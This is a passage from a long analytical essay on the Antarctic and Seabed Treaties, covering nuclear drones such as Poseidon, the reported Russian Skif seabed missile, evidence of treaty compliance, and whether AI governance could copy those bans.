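The Strategist also concludes that the treaty does not seem to ban a drone that travels underwater. It adds that an expansive reading might cover one, because the drone would explode close to the coast and the seabed to spread as much fallout as possible. That argument is weak because Article I concerns where a government puts a weapon before using it, not where the weapon explodes. Nuclear torpedoes already existed in 1969, so the drafters knew they were leaving out weapons that travel through the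 water. In October of that year, Sweden's delegate warned the committee that governments might treat whatever a partial ban left out as legitimate.

Drifting is lawful for the same reason, and crewed missile submarines do much the same on patrol. Holding a steady depth is difficult for a drone, though. A craft slightly heavier than the surrounding water sinks and a lighter one rises, so it has to adjust its ballast or keep moving. Anchoring the drone with a cable would be simpler, but it would then closely resemble the anchored nuclear mine that Leonard said the treaty would ban. A Russian lawyer could answer that Leonard also said the treaty would allow submarines to anchor.

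The container is the clearest case because, like a nuclear missile silo, it would be illegal even when empty. Leonard said in 1969 that a facility designed for nuclear weapons would not be exempt merely because it could also use conventional ones, and Chalfont took this to mean that any installation able to fire both was illegal. This would answer a Russian defence based on Lemmer's view that some Poseidons might carry conventional warheads or none. Russia could lawfully install such a container inside its own 12-mile zone, although that would contradict the promise that the Soviet Union and the other parties made in 1989.

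Nothing published suggests that Poseidon or Haeil can crawl. If a later drone could both crawl and swim, its owner could claim Leonard's exemption even if the drone spent nearly all its time on the ocean floor. According to The Strategist, a drone that crawled or rested on the bottom would fall more clearly within the treaty than one that swam.

### A drone at rest

A government defending a drone resting on the seabed would rely on Leonard's exact words. He spoke of "vehicles which can navigate in the water above the sea-bed", and did not require them to be warships or to have crews. A Poseidon would travel to its position, settle on the bottom and leave under its own power. Nobody would build anything on the ocean floor or attach anything to it, so the government could argue that the drone had stopped there, much as a submarine does, and had not been emplaced.

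But Leonard was describing a ship that carries weapons, with a crew that can sail it home. Poseidon's vehicle and warhead are a single object, which is destroyed when it attacks. The law of the sea defines a warship partly by its crew and commanding officer, and Poseidon has neither. If it lay on the bottom for months with no task except to attack on a signal, it would serve the same purpose as a nuclear mine.

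*The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems* (Nasu and Letts, 2020) examines whether an armed autonomous craft is a warship, a torpedo or a naval mine. The classification largely determines whether the Seabed Treaty bans a drone resting on the seabed, because a ship may lawfully rest there but a nuclear mine may not.

Calling a nuclear-armed drone a torpedo does not help its owner much, because navies already have a weapon that is both a torpedo and a mine. From the late 1970s the United States used CAPTOR, a capsule anchored to the seabed that released a conventional torpedo when it detected a submarine. The US Navy classed it as a mine because it lay in wait for its target. If the torpedo had been nuclear, the capsule would have been illegal under the 1971 treaty beyond the 12-mile zone, even though the torpedo would have travelled to its target.

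The better reading is that a short stop to hide from a passing ship or deal with a fault is lawful, but a planned wait of weeks or months is not. Otherwise a state could lay nuclear mines all over the deep ocean and make them legal by fitting each one with a motor. Russia could still reasonably argue otherwise, because the treaty sets no time limit, Leonard gave none for submarines, and no court or review conference has ruled on the point.

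North Korea is not a party to the treaty, so it could, without breaching the treaty, place Haeils on the floor of the Yellow Sea, most of which is shallow enough for them. The drones could probably wait there only as long as their batteries lasted, because a diesel engine needs air. Russia has promised not to assist others, and would break that promise if its engineers helped North Korea station nuclear drones on the seabed beyond 12 miles.

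### Pedrozo's case against the drones

Pedrozo asks whether a state could lawfully use these drones in war, and concludes that Poseidon and Haeil are "likely unlawful weapons per se", meaning unlawful whatever the circumstances. His analysis does not deal with the Seabed Treaty.

He relies on two 1977 agreements to which both Russia and North Korea are parties. The Environmental Modification Convention forbids the hostile use of techniques that manipulate natural processes, if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. Government experts took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months, or about a season. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids methods of war that a state intends or should expect to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. The damage must meet all three conditions, and the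 International Committee of the Red Cross takes "long-term" to mean decades.

Pedrozo argues that a drone which sent a radioactive wave over a coastal city would probably breach the convention, because it would use the sea itself as a weapon. The experts who negotiated the convention listed tsunamis among their examples, which supports him. But his argument depends on the size of the wave, and Lemmer expects an underwater explosion to do less damage than the same bomb set off in the air. If the drone could not raise a wave large enough to flood a city, most of the damage would come from blast and fallout, which are effects of the bomb and not of manipulating a natural process.

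Contamination alone could still breach Additional Protocol I. The Strategist reported that the warhead would probably contain cobalt, which the explosion would turn into radioactive cobalt-60. Cobalt-60 has a half-life of 5.27 years, so about 3% would remain after 26 years. Whether the damage would last for decades depends on how much cobalt the warhead held, and Russia has not confirmed that it holds any. An older dispute is whether the protocol's new rules cover nuclear weapons at all. Britain and France declared when they ratified it that those rules apply only to conventional weapons.

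The claim that the drones are unlawful in themselves is the hardest part to defend. The Russian defence ministry said in July 2018 that Poseidon would also attack aircraft carrier groups, though some analysts doubt that it could find and follow moving ships. But a nuclear explosion among warships in mid-ocean would not flood a city, and if Poseidon has even one lawful use, the planned attack on a coast is illegal, not the weapon itself.

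Even if Pedrozo is right, the two 1977 agreements concern hostile use and would not prohibit a government from stationing an armed drone off another country's coast in peacetime. The Seabed Treaty might prohibit this, but only if the drone touches the bottom.

The law of the sea also requires submarines passing through another state's territorial waters to travel on the surface. According to The Strategist, it is unclear whether this applies to uncrewed craft. However, the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea refers to "submarines and other underwater vehicles", which seems to cover a drone. On that reading, a Poseidon that travelled under water to within 12 miles of New York would violate American sovereignty, whether or not it stopped.

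### What an observer could see

Suppose a survey ship photographs a 20-metre drone on the seabed 300 km from the nearest coast. The drone is probably lawful if it has stopped there for an hour and probably unlawful if Russia has stationed it there for a year, but a single photograph would look much the same in both cases.

Several kinds of evidence would help:

- **Time.** The observer could return after some weeks. Sediment on the casing or animals growing on it would suggest a long stay.
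- **Attachments.** A cradle, an anchor or a cable running to a receiver would show that somebody had prepared the position.
- **Support ships.** Lemmer expects that a seabed version of Poseidon would need special ships to retrieve it, and names Akademik Aleksandrov, which entered service in 2020, as one that could do the work. If such a ship kept returning to the same spot, it would give the position away.

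Proving that the drone carries a nuclear warhead is harder. Even a detector held against the casing might pick up radiation from Poseidon's reactor rather than from a warhead. Russia could say that the drone was an unarmed test model that had broken down, and refuse an inspection.

The observer would have to find the drone first. Poseidon's depth limit narrows the search, because only about an eighth of the ocean floor lies less than 1,000 metres down. But a single ship working at the pace of the 2018 search for flight MH370 would need most of a century to scan that area, and the drone could move in the meantime. Following the carrier submarines would be more practical. Belgorod and Khabarovsk can probably carry six Poseidons each, and Lemmer cites Russian reports of a planned total of 30 on four submarines. But even a navy that tracked Belgorod closely might not hear it release a drone.

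The parties could make the observer's job easier without amending the treaty. The 1977 review conference recorded a shared reading of the rules on consultation, and a new conference could do the same for "emplace". It could agree that any uncrewed craft with a nuclear weapon counts as emplaced whenever it rests on the seabed more than 12 miles from the coast. An observer would then no longer have to measure how long the craft had been there or guess what its owner intended. This reading would carry little weight without Russia's agreement. The United States might hesitate too, because it has long defended wide freedom for its own underwater craft.

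The two governments could also strike an informal bargain. The Strategist points to the understanding that ended the 1962 Cuban missile crisis and kept Soviet ballistic missiles out of Cuba. In 1970 Washington relied on it to stop work on a Soviet submarine base at Cienfuegos, Cuba. A similar understanding could keep nuclear drones away from each country's shores without settling what "emplace" means. But compliance would be harder to check, because nobody could photograph a drone lying 800 metres under water the way American aircraft photographed the construction at Cienfuegos.

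## Compliance, and how much of it the treaties caused

No government is publicly known to have formally accused another of breaking either treaty's arms provisions. An Australian official told a parliamentary inquiry in 2024 that this was true of Antarctica, and the seabed treaty's last review conference, in 1989, found that every party had kept the ban. The most serious allegation came in May 2026, when German journalists reported that Russia was developing a nuclear missile that would be stationed on the ocean floor. If the report is right, it is also evidence about why both treaties have such good records.

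### Who would have complained

The United States accuses other countries of breaking arms agreements more often than most governments do, and American law requires the president to report on compliance every year. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) covers 2024. It finds North Korea in breach of its nuclear obligations and refers to Russia's "ongoing violations" of New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It says the United States kept all its own agreements. It has no chapter on Antarctica or the seabed.

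That silence is some evidence of compliance, because the State Department readily accuses other countries. The Federation of American Scientists, in *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, criticised an earlier edition for blaming other countries on little evidence. But the 2025 report leaves out any concern that relates only to future compliance, and some findings appear only in secret annexes. So a seabed missile still in development would be missing from the public text even if American officials were worried about it.

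The lack of reported violations is also stronger evidence of compliance in Antarctica than on the seabed. Observers have inspected dozens of Antarctic stations and reported no weapons programme, but very few governments have ever been able to look for a weapons container on the deep seabed.

### Awkward cases

The US Navy ran a small nuclear reactor at McMurdo station from 1962 to 1972. The Antarctic Treaty allows reactors but not the disposal of radioactive waste. The McMurdo reactor contaminated the ground around it. The navy took the reactor apart and shipped it to the United States with more than 10,000 tonnes of rock and soil, and the clean-up lasted until 1979. No party is on record as having complained that the contamination amounted to disposal, though a strict critic could say it did.

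The US Army had run a similar reactor in the early 1960s at Camp Century, a base under the Greenland ice. Denmark, which governs Greenland, let the army discharge radioactive waste water into the ice sheet, and the army left it there when it took the reactor home. Attitudes to pollution changed between the two clean-ups, so the treaty is not the only possible reason for the difference. Still, McMurdo is one of the few places where the Antarctic Treaty clearly cost a government money, because Article V ruled out the cheap option of burying the waste on site.

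The 1982 Falklands war was a harder test, since Argentina and Britain were both parties to the Antarctic Treaty and had overlapping claims. The Falklands lie at about 52° South, outside the treaty area, but the fighting came very close to its boundary at 60° South. The last Argentine position to surrender was a small naval station on Southern Thule in the South Sandwich Islands, about 60 km north of the boundary. British forces took it on 20 June. Both countries also had stations on the Antarctic Peninsula, and neither attacked the other there. That same month, both sent delegates to talks in Wellington on mining in Antarctica.

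Nuclear weapons have ended up on the ocean floor since 1971 because submarines carrying them have sunk. The Soviet submarine K-219 went down in the Atlantic in October 1986 with ballistic missiles aboard, and Komsomolets sank in the Norwegian Sea in April 1989 with two nuclear torpedoes. The third review conference on the Seabed Treaty met five months later and still found full compliance. This was consistent with the treaty, which forbids placing a weapon on the seabed but does not cover losing one there.

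### Skif

On 21 May 2026, the German public broadcasters WDR and NDR published a report based on months of work with satellite images, Russian scientific databases, historical documents and interviews. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s secret “Skythen” project would station nuclear missiles on seabed* (2026), they cited Western intelligence sources who believe that Russia wants to hide ballistic missiles on the seabed, several hundred metres down, and launch them by remote signal. NATO sources call the missile Skif, the Russian word for Scythian, and describe it as a version of Sineva, which Russian submarines already carry. They say it has a range of up to several thousand kilometres and was first tested some years ago.

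The report describes two vessels: Zvezdochka, a 96-metre ship from Severodvinsk with cranes and ramps for handling heavy equipment at sea, and Sarov, an experimental submarine. Fakti's *The secret Russian project Scythia* (2026), a Bulgarian account of the German findings, adds that it is not certain whether Russia has deployed any missiles or got beyond the design phase.

Neither NATO nor the Russian defence ministry would comment, and the Russian embassy in Berlin said it had no information. People in Russia had talked about the weapon for years. Antena 3's *Putin ar pregăti amplasarea de rachete nucleare pe fundul mării*, a Romanian retelling, mentions Russian patents for similar technology from the late 1990s. Viktor Bondarev, a former commander of Russia's Aerospace Forces, told a Russian news agency in 2017 that the country's arsenal already included Skif missiles hidden on the seabed.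 In November 2025 a commentator on the Russian site www1.ru described the missile as an answer to Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system. In his version, a submarine drops a sealed container that can lie on the bottom for months before it turns upright and fires.

These accounts do not fit together well. Bondarev described a weapon in service, while the NATO sources seem unsure whether it has been deployed. He was also an air force general, so he was not responsible for the navy's seabed projects. The commentator says a submarine lays the containers, but the German report says Zvezdochka mainly does this. Some reports have also used the name Skif for a version of the Poseidon drone that would launch from the seabed. Portal Obronny's Polish article *Rosja rozmieszcza broń jądrową na dnie wód rosyjskich?* notes that reports of planned Skif trials from Sarov were circulating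 as early as 2013. Sarov has also been used in Poseidon tests, so those early reports may have confused the two weapons.

Zvezdochka's movements prove little by themselves. According to The Maritime Executive's *Russia May Have Revived the Idea of a Seabed Ballistic Missile Launcher* (2026), the ship belongs to Russia's Main Directorate for Deep-Sea Research (GUGI) and probably handles its deep-diving craft and experimental weapons. *Seabed War*, from the British defence institute RUSI, lists installing interception equipment among GUGI's tasks. A ship that does such work would lower heavy objects to the seabed whether or not any of them held a missile.

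Helge Adrians, a German naval officer and visiting researcher at the think tank SWP, told the broadcasters that such missiles would be costly to neutralise and would let Russia save on submarines and crews. He also thought that currents, silt, power supply and communications would probably keep the system small. The military historian Matthias Uhl thought its main value was political, as a way to intimidate other countries. Adrians repeated the outline in a Croatian interview on 29 May, 24sata's *Rusi žele nuklearne rakete na dnu mora* (2026), and placed the containers in the Russian Arctic. No government has publicly confirmed the report since then or produced evidence for it.

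The annual survey by Kristensen and colleagues, with estimates as of March 2026, discusses Poseidon at length but does not list Skif among Russia's submarine and naval weapons. The survey relies on open sources, so the omission mainly shows that there was no good public evidence of a deployed missile. The American government probably knows more. Its early-warning satellites detect the heat of ballistic missile launches, and a missile fired from a spot where no submarine was operating would stand out. Russia has probably worked on a seabed missile at some level, but there is no public proof that one is in place.

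### Russian waters and the 12-mile line

Most news accounts said that the Seabed Treaty bans nuclear weapons only in international waters and that Russia's Skif missile would go into Russian ones. *Разведка НАТО заподозрила Россию в разработке подводных ядерных ракет*, in the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, says more precisely that the ban does not cover a state's own territorial waters. People often use "Russian waters" to mean the whole economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from the coast, but the exemption ends at 12. A missile container on the seabed 50 miles off the Kola Peninsula would be illegal even though it was in Russia's economic zone.

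Russia has suitable places inside the line. Severodvinsk is on the White Sea, which Russia treats entirely as internal waters and which is over 300 metres deep at its deepest point. Most European capitals are within 3,000 km, so a missile there would not need an especially long range. Unless otherwise noted, the table assumes a launch container built for a nuclear missile.

| Russian action | Inside the 12-mile zone | Beyond it |
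|---|---|---|
| Lowering an empty container | Lawful | Unlawful |
| Test launch with no warhead | Lawful | Unlawful, because the ban covers installations for testing |
| Leaving an armed missile in wait | Lawful, but contrary to the political pledge of 1989 | Unlawful |
| Lowering a container built only for conventional missiles | Lawful | Lawful under this treaty |

The Seabed Treaty has never restricted building such a missile on land, but for about 15 years Russia was under a stricter rule. START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons, banned both sides from producing, testing or deploying missile launchers for the ocean floor. The ban expressly covered lakes, rivers and the coastal zone that the Seabed Treaty exempts. SALT II, signed in 1979, had a similar clause but never entered into force. START I lapsed in December 2009. New START, which replaced it, did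 not repeat the clause and expired in February 2026.

Anyone who filed Russian patents for a seabed launcher in the late 1990s was therefore working on something the government had promised not to produce or test, though filing a patent did not break that promise. Press reports of planned trials date from 2013, after START I had ended. This is the order one would expect if START I had held the project back, but the dates come from press reports and intelligence sources and may be wrong.

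### What the other parties could do

If Russia keeps the containers within 12 miles of its coast, Article III gives other states almost no means of checking them, because their right of observation starts at the same line as the ban. They can photograph Severodvinsk from space and follow Zvezdochka on the open sea. They could also ask Russia, directly or at a new review conference, whether it stands by the 1989 pledge on the coastal zone, but Russia could refuse to answer without breaking any rule.

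States could use the full procedure for a container beyond 12 miles, up to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. A dispute over weapons in space shows what to expect. In February 2024 the White House confirmed that Russia was developing a "troubling" anti-satellite weapon, and American officials later said that it might put a nuclear device in space. Kristensen and colleagues note that placing one in orbit would violate the Outer Space Treaty. That April the United States and Japan proposed a Security Council resolution reminding states of their duty not to do so. Russia vetoed it, but had to do so in public and explain why.

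No NATO government has taken a comparable step over Skif. Speaking to journalists through unnamed intelligence sources is easier, because governments do not have to reveal how they know or defend a legal claim. They may also accept that a missile off Russia's own coast would be legal, which would leave them little to accuse Russia of.

### What the Pentagon studied in 1980

Submarines are the simplest explanation for the absence of weapons on the seabed. A submarine is harder to find than a weapons capsule on the bottom, and its crew can report faults and return to port for repairs.

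American planning after 1971 largely supports this. In the late 1970s the US Air Force wanted a safe place to base the MX, a large new missile, because Soviet warheads were becoming accurate enough to destroy missiles in silos. The Pentagon considered many ideas, and a 1980 study included Orca, the old plan for missile capsules on the seabed. According to Fakti, the study judged the design durable and cheap, with little risk that an enemy would destroy it. But it would be difficult to send data to the missiles, or even to check that they worked, without revealing where they were.

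The accounts of the German report give these technical difficulties as the reason for dropping Orca and do not mention the Seabed Treaty. This is weak evidence that the treaty played no part. Journalists summarising an old study may leave out a legal objection, and a planner in 1980 would have known that the design was illegal beyond 12 miles and that SALT II would ban it everywhere. When Congress's Office of Technology Assessment identified five workable ways of basing the MX in 1981, the only one at sea was a fleet of small submarines. No treaty prohibited that plan, so the choice fits either a technical or a legal explanation. The air force eventually put the missiles in existing silos.

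Orca's low price gave the seabed some appeal. According to The Maritime Executive, it would have cost about a tenth as much as a submarine-launched missile, including operating expenses. That estimate presumably came from General Dynamics, which designed Orca in the early 1960s and had reason to be optimistic. The US Navy nevertheless chose submarines before any seabed ban existed, buying 41 of them with their missiles for about $125 billion in today's money.

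Submarines are better value for a rich navy than for a poor one. Kristensen and colleagues count 13 Russian missile submarines. The five that carry the Sineva missile date from 1985 to 1992, and each of the newer boats has taken about eight years to build. Russia also spends heavily to protect them. ICIJ's *Russia secretly acquired Western technology to protect its nuclear submarine fleet* reports that a firm secretly linked to a Russian defence contractor bought more than $50 million worth of Western equipment for Harmony, a network of seabed sensors that listens for enemy submarines in the Barents Sea. A government with these costs might well find a cheap container attractive, especially one that uses a missile it already makes. The lack of interest in seabed weapons that helped protect the Seabed Treaty in 1971 could therefore fade for reasons unrelated to law.

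### States that were free to do it

The coastal exemption provides a rough test of whether the Seabed Treaty restrained governments. If they had badly wanted seabed missiles and only the treaty was stopping them, some should have placed missiles in their own exempt coastal zones. From 1972 until SALT II in 1979, no agreement specifically stopped the United States or the Soviet Union from doing this, and neither is known to have done so. France has never joined the treaty and has had missile submarines since the early 1970s, but it has not put weapons on the seabed either. China was equally free to do so until it joined in 1991. This is the best evidence that states kept weapons off the seabed mainly because they had little use for them there.

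The experiment has flaws. Coastal waters are often shallow and busy, which makes them a poor hiding place, and a deployment there would have alarmed the other side for little gain. China had few missiles to spare. A superpower might have wanted capsules in the deep ocean but found the coastal belt useless, in which case the treaty did constrain it.

If Skif is real and Russia does keep it in coastal waters, Russia would be the first government known to have wanted this weapon and stayed inside the line. The treaty may have changed where Russia puts the missile without preventing it, but Russia would have good reasons to stay close to shore even without the treaty. Guards can reach the containers more easily there, and a cable from land could supply power and orders, which would remove the main difficulties the Pentagon identified.

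Agreements that banned weapons a state did want have fared much worse. In 2014, for example, the United States accused Russia of developing and testing a ground-launched missile forbidden by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Kremlin denied this, the United States withdrew in 2019, and in early 2026 debris in Ukraine confirmed that Russia had fired the missile in the war. Russia has also left the treaty on conventional forces in Europe and withdrawn its ratification of the nuclear test ban. It could leave the Seabed Treaty on three months' notice but has not done so, which makes sense if the treaty forbids nothing Russia needs.

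The clauses in SALT II and START I suggest otherwise. American and Soviet negotiators twice extended the ban to the coastal zone, which they would hardly have done if neither side could imagine the other building seabed missiles. Each side seems to have been willing to forgo these missiles as long as the other did too. The Seabed Treaty may have helped by keeping both navies from starting programmes only out of fear of the other's. Such an effect would leave few traces in the archives, because officials would have had little reason to write about a fear that never arose.

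### Missiles in the ice and soldiers on the peninsula

How much the treaty explains compliance in Antarctica depends on the kind of military activity. Geography is enough to explain the absence of long-range missiles. Moscow is more than 13,000 km from the nearest Antarctic coast and Washington more than 11,000 km, and each superpower had much closer places from which to threaten the other. Ice alone did not deter planners. In the early 1960s the US Army planned to hide up to 600 missiles in tunnels under the Greenland ice, about 4,200 km from Moscow. It used Camp Century as a testing ground for the scheme, called Project Iceworm, but gave up because the ice shifted and squeezed the tunnels.

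Argentina, Britain and Chile did have a reason to want small military posts on the Antarctic Peninsula, which all three claim. In 1949 they agreed not to send warships south of 60° South that season, apart from routine movements, and they renewed the promise every year. The agreement did not prevent the shooting at Hope Bay in 1952, but there has been no comparable incident on the peninsula since the Antarctic Treaty took effect.

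The same three countries kept quarrelling over islands further north. Argentina put its station on Southern Thule in 1976, and in December 1978 it came close to war with Chile over islands in the Beagle Channel, at about 55° South. After the 1982 war, Britain built a large air base on the Falklands. The freeze on claims is probably a large part of the reason the peninsula stayed calmer, because it meant a garrison there could not help a country gain title.

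The Falklands also have a civilian population to defend and are far easier to supply, so the comparison exaggerates the treaty's effect. Even so, the case that the treaty changed behaviour is stronger here than for nuclear weapons in Antarctica or on the seabed, because these governments had shown they were willing to use force in the region.

### Evidence that would settle it

Several findings would help to separate the effect of the treaties from simple lack of interest:

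- **The files behind the 1980 study.** If lawyers at the Pentagon told the designers to drop Orca because of the Seabed Treaty, then the treaty did some of the work. If the files show that it failed on communications before anyone raised the law, the credit belongs to the submarines.
- **Soviet naval archives from the 1970s.** A proposal for seabed missiles that the foreign ministry blocked would be the best evidence of all, as the Soviet Union had no free press or legislature to make it comply. An archive with no proposals would suggest that its navy never wanted them.
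- **The position of any Skif container.** One in deep water beyond 12 miles would show that the ban does not hold once a major power wants the weapon. A cluster just inside the line, with better sites a short way outside it, would be good evidence that Moscow takes the line seriously.
- **Military plans for Antarctica that governments dropped on legal advice.** The McMurdo clean-up shows that Article V affected American spending. A plan for a military post on the peninsula, cancelled because of Article I, would show the same for the arms ban.

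## Does AI meet the conditions that made these bans possible?

Governments found it fairly easy to keep weapons out of Antarctica and off the seabed, partly because of what those places were like. AI shares few of these advantages, although some narrow military uses come closer than the technology as a whole.

AI here mainly means the large systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, which companies train on vast amounts of text, images and computer code. Engineers call a trained system a model, and the most capable models at any given time frontier models. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Armed forces also use smaller models for single tasks, such as spotting vehicles in drone footage. An AI red line is a specific behaviour or use that states agree to forbid outright, such as letting a machine decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

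### Six conditions from 1959 and 1971

The history of the two treaties suggests six conditions that made agreement easier.

| Condition | Antarctica, 1959 | Seabed, 1971 |
|---|---|---|
| Low present military value | American officials saw no likely military use in the near future | Submarines already hid missiles better than the ocean floor could |
| A boundary anyone can locate | The 60th parallel | A line 12 miles from the coast |
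| Activity visible from outside | Stations stand on open ice and need ships or aircraft to supply them | Building a launcher would take large ships, though the finished object would be hard to find |
| Few capable states | Twelve governments had programmes there, and only two were building long-range missiles | In practice, two |
| Little money at stake | Nobody was mining, and the treaty left fishing on the high seas alone | The treaty left oil, gas and minerals alone |
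| A side benefit for each signatory | A freeze on rival claims, and the right to inspect | Credit for disarmament for the superpowers, and a promise of further talks for the rest |

Two successes are thin evidence for this list of conditions, because they cannot show what happens when a condition is missing. A wider comparison supports several of the conditions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to modern nuclear treaties. They found that bans on taking weapons into new domains, such as Antarctica and the Moon, succeeded only when the weapons had little military value there and the rule set a clear focal point, meaning a limit that everyone recognises without further explanation. Agreement was also easier when few states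 had to take part. They consider military value the most important factor but not the only one, since most states have given up chemical weapons although they are useful in battle.

Scharre and Lamberth rate both the Antarctic and seabed treaties successful. They count an agreement as a success if states held back, so they could rate a treaty successful even if no government had wanted to place weapons in the areas it covers.

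### Military value and money

Armed forces already use AI and expect a great deal from it. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, a 2026 article by the security researcher Muhammad Amir for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, describes how cheap drones and AI-assisted targeting changed the battlefield in Ukraine faster than any treaty could regulate them. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop military uses for their frontier models. In 1958 even the head of the US Navy, who opposed an Antarctic treaty, doubted that bases there were practicable, whereas few service chiefs would now doubt that AI has practical military uses.

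Some expectations of AI's military value may be too high. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that talk of a "game-changing" technology may not match military investment and could itself discourage governments from accepting limits. But governments decide whether to give up a weapon based on what they believe about it, and American officials in 1958 also acted on untested beliefs about Antarctica.

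AI also differs from nuclear weapons in how much of it a country can use. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a collection of extracts for students, lists this among the differences between AI and early nuclear technology. Once a country can strike back after any attack, additional nuclear weapons add little to its security. This made seabed missiles easier to give up in 1971, when American submarines could already strike back. AI has no obvious level at which more of it stops being useful.

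Much more money is also at stake with AI. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, sold about $115 billion of data-centre equipment in the year to January 2025, and its sales have grown since. No sizeable industry stood to lose from the Antarctic ban in 1959.

Antarctica's later history shows how much money affects whether governments agree. They banned mining, which nobody was doing, but failed to renew a rule on krill fishing, where several of them have fleets. A general limit on AI would be closer to the krill case, because it would restrict the main business of some of the world's largest companies. A ban on one military use would cost those companies much less.

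### A line that stays put

The economist Thomas Schelling, whom BlueDot Impact quotes, argued that the strongest limits are conspicuous, simple, and based on differences in kind, not degree. With poison gas, for example, a rule of "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom, which "no gas" avoids. The ban on nuclear weapons south of 60° South is just as simple.

A "No AI" rule would be harder to define than these bans, because experts disagree about which software counts as AI. It would also cover ordinary military uses, such as predicting when an engine will need repair. Lamberth and Scharre compare such a ban to nineteenth-century governments agreeing on "No industrialization".

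Some researchers would limit the computing power used to train AI models, because it is measurable. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose limits on the number of calculations used to train a model. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If frontier models improved at that rate, a limit set today at the amount a dangerous model needs would be 16 times too high after three years, or four halvings, and governments would have to keep lowering it. Scher and colleagues accept that technical progress could make their agreement less effective.

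A cap on computing power is more like the 1958 definition of the continental shelf, which shifted with drilling technology, than the Seabed Treaty's fixed 12-mile line. A rule against one use, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons, would stay the same as the technology improved.

### What outsiders can see

AI is mostly software, which is hard to observe from outside. A missile that uses AI to choose its target may look identical to one that does not. An observer can see an autonomous vehicle's sensors but not the program that interprets their signals.

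Even if inspectors had complete access to a weapon, a government could replace its software within hours of their departure. Antarctic inspectors do not have this problem; the waste at Molodezhnaya, for example, stayed in place for years between visits. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that inspections will remain a weak way to check AI unless states can solve the problem, perhaps by monitoring the software continuously or building its limits into the hardware.

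Antarctica's closest parallel to AI is the satellite dish, which looks the same whether it serves climate scientists or a navy. Dishes are a small part of what inspectors check there, but almost everything an inspector checked in AI would raise the same difficulty.

The buildings that house the chips are easier to see, since satellites can photograph them and the largest use as much electricity as a city. But a photograph cannot show whether the chips are training a translation program or a system for planning air strikes. Observers in 1971 faced a simpler question, because a nuclear missile launcher anchored to the seabed had no plausible civilian purpose.

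### Few builders, many users

Only a few states can train frontier models, which is the closest AI comes to meeting one of the six conditions. *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) names the United States and China as the leaders, with the European Union behind and Russia further back. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A few governments could therefore control the chip supply, much as two superpowers could settle the terms of the Seabed Treaty.

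The United States has tried to use this position against China. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced AI chips and of the machines for making them. Lamberth and Scharre wrote in 2023 that the controls would shut China out of the most advanced AI if they succeeded. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, within a year of the restrictions the Chinese company SMIC was making chips for a Huawei phone, of a kind the controls were meant to prevent. The controls slowed China down because it still depended on foreign suppliers for much of its advanced equipment, but they did not shut it out.

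The group's small size matters less once a model exists, because a trained model is a set of computer files. Anyone who obtains the files can copy them, and running the model takes far less computing power than training it. Free equivalents of two early American systems, the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E, appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals. Files for Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto an internet forum in 2023, although the company had tried to limit who received them.

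In June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by switching them off for every user. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Anthropic pointed out that people could already reproduce the flagged vulnerability in rival systems. Stopping one company therefore did not remove the capability the government was worried about.

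Companies build AI, which also changes the negotiation. McNamara notes that governments developed nuclear weapons and kept them under lock and key, whereas the US military now relies heavily on civilian innovation. In 1969 the American delegation in Geneva could speak for everyone in the country who might put a missile on the seabed. A delegation negotiating about AI would have to make promises on behalf of private firms, and its government would need domestic laws to keep those promises.

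### What each government would gain

An AI agreement would also need to offer each government something it wanted, as the Antarctic Treaty did with its freeze on claims and its right of inspection.

Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. If governments shared his view of the danger, avoiding it would be a bigger benefit than anything the 1959 treaty offered, but many do not, or not strongly enough to act. Scher and colleagues, who designed their agreement for the same purpose, admit that the political will for it does not yet exist.

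The two treaties also treated their main negotiators alike, because nobody had to remove a weapon already in place. But a freeze on frontier AI would preserve an American lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a study by the research organisation RAND that finds the same problem in the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to keep the United States dominant. China could object to an AI freeze for the same reason, unless the freeze covered only things neither country had done.

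The chance to inspect a rival's sites would probably attract states less under an AI treaty than it did in Antarctica, where American officials wanted to see inside Soviet stations and had little to hide in their own. With AI, both sides would have a great deal to hide. The United States was in that position on the seabed in 1969, and Scharre and Lamberth use the case to show why states resist intrusive checks.

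### The case for copying the treaties

Supporters of the analogy can point out that rivalry did not prevent either treaty. Argentina and Britain signed the Antarctic Treaty seven years after the shooting at Hope Bay, and the United States signed it although its Joint Chiefs of Staff had opposed international control. Competition between the United States and China therefore does not by itself rule out a ban on some uses of AI.

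Hatz finds that researchers often attribute the difficulty of governing AI to the lack of any event as alarming as the bombing of Hiroshima. Governments banned nuclear weapons in Antarctica and on the deep ocean floor before any had exploded in either place. But they knew from Hiroshima what such a weapon could do, and they have no comparable knowledge of advanced AI.

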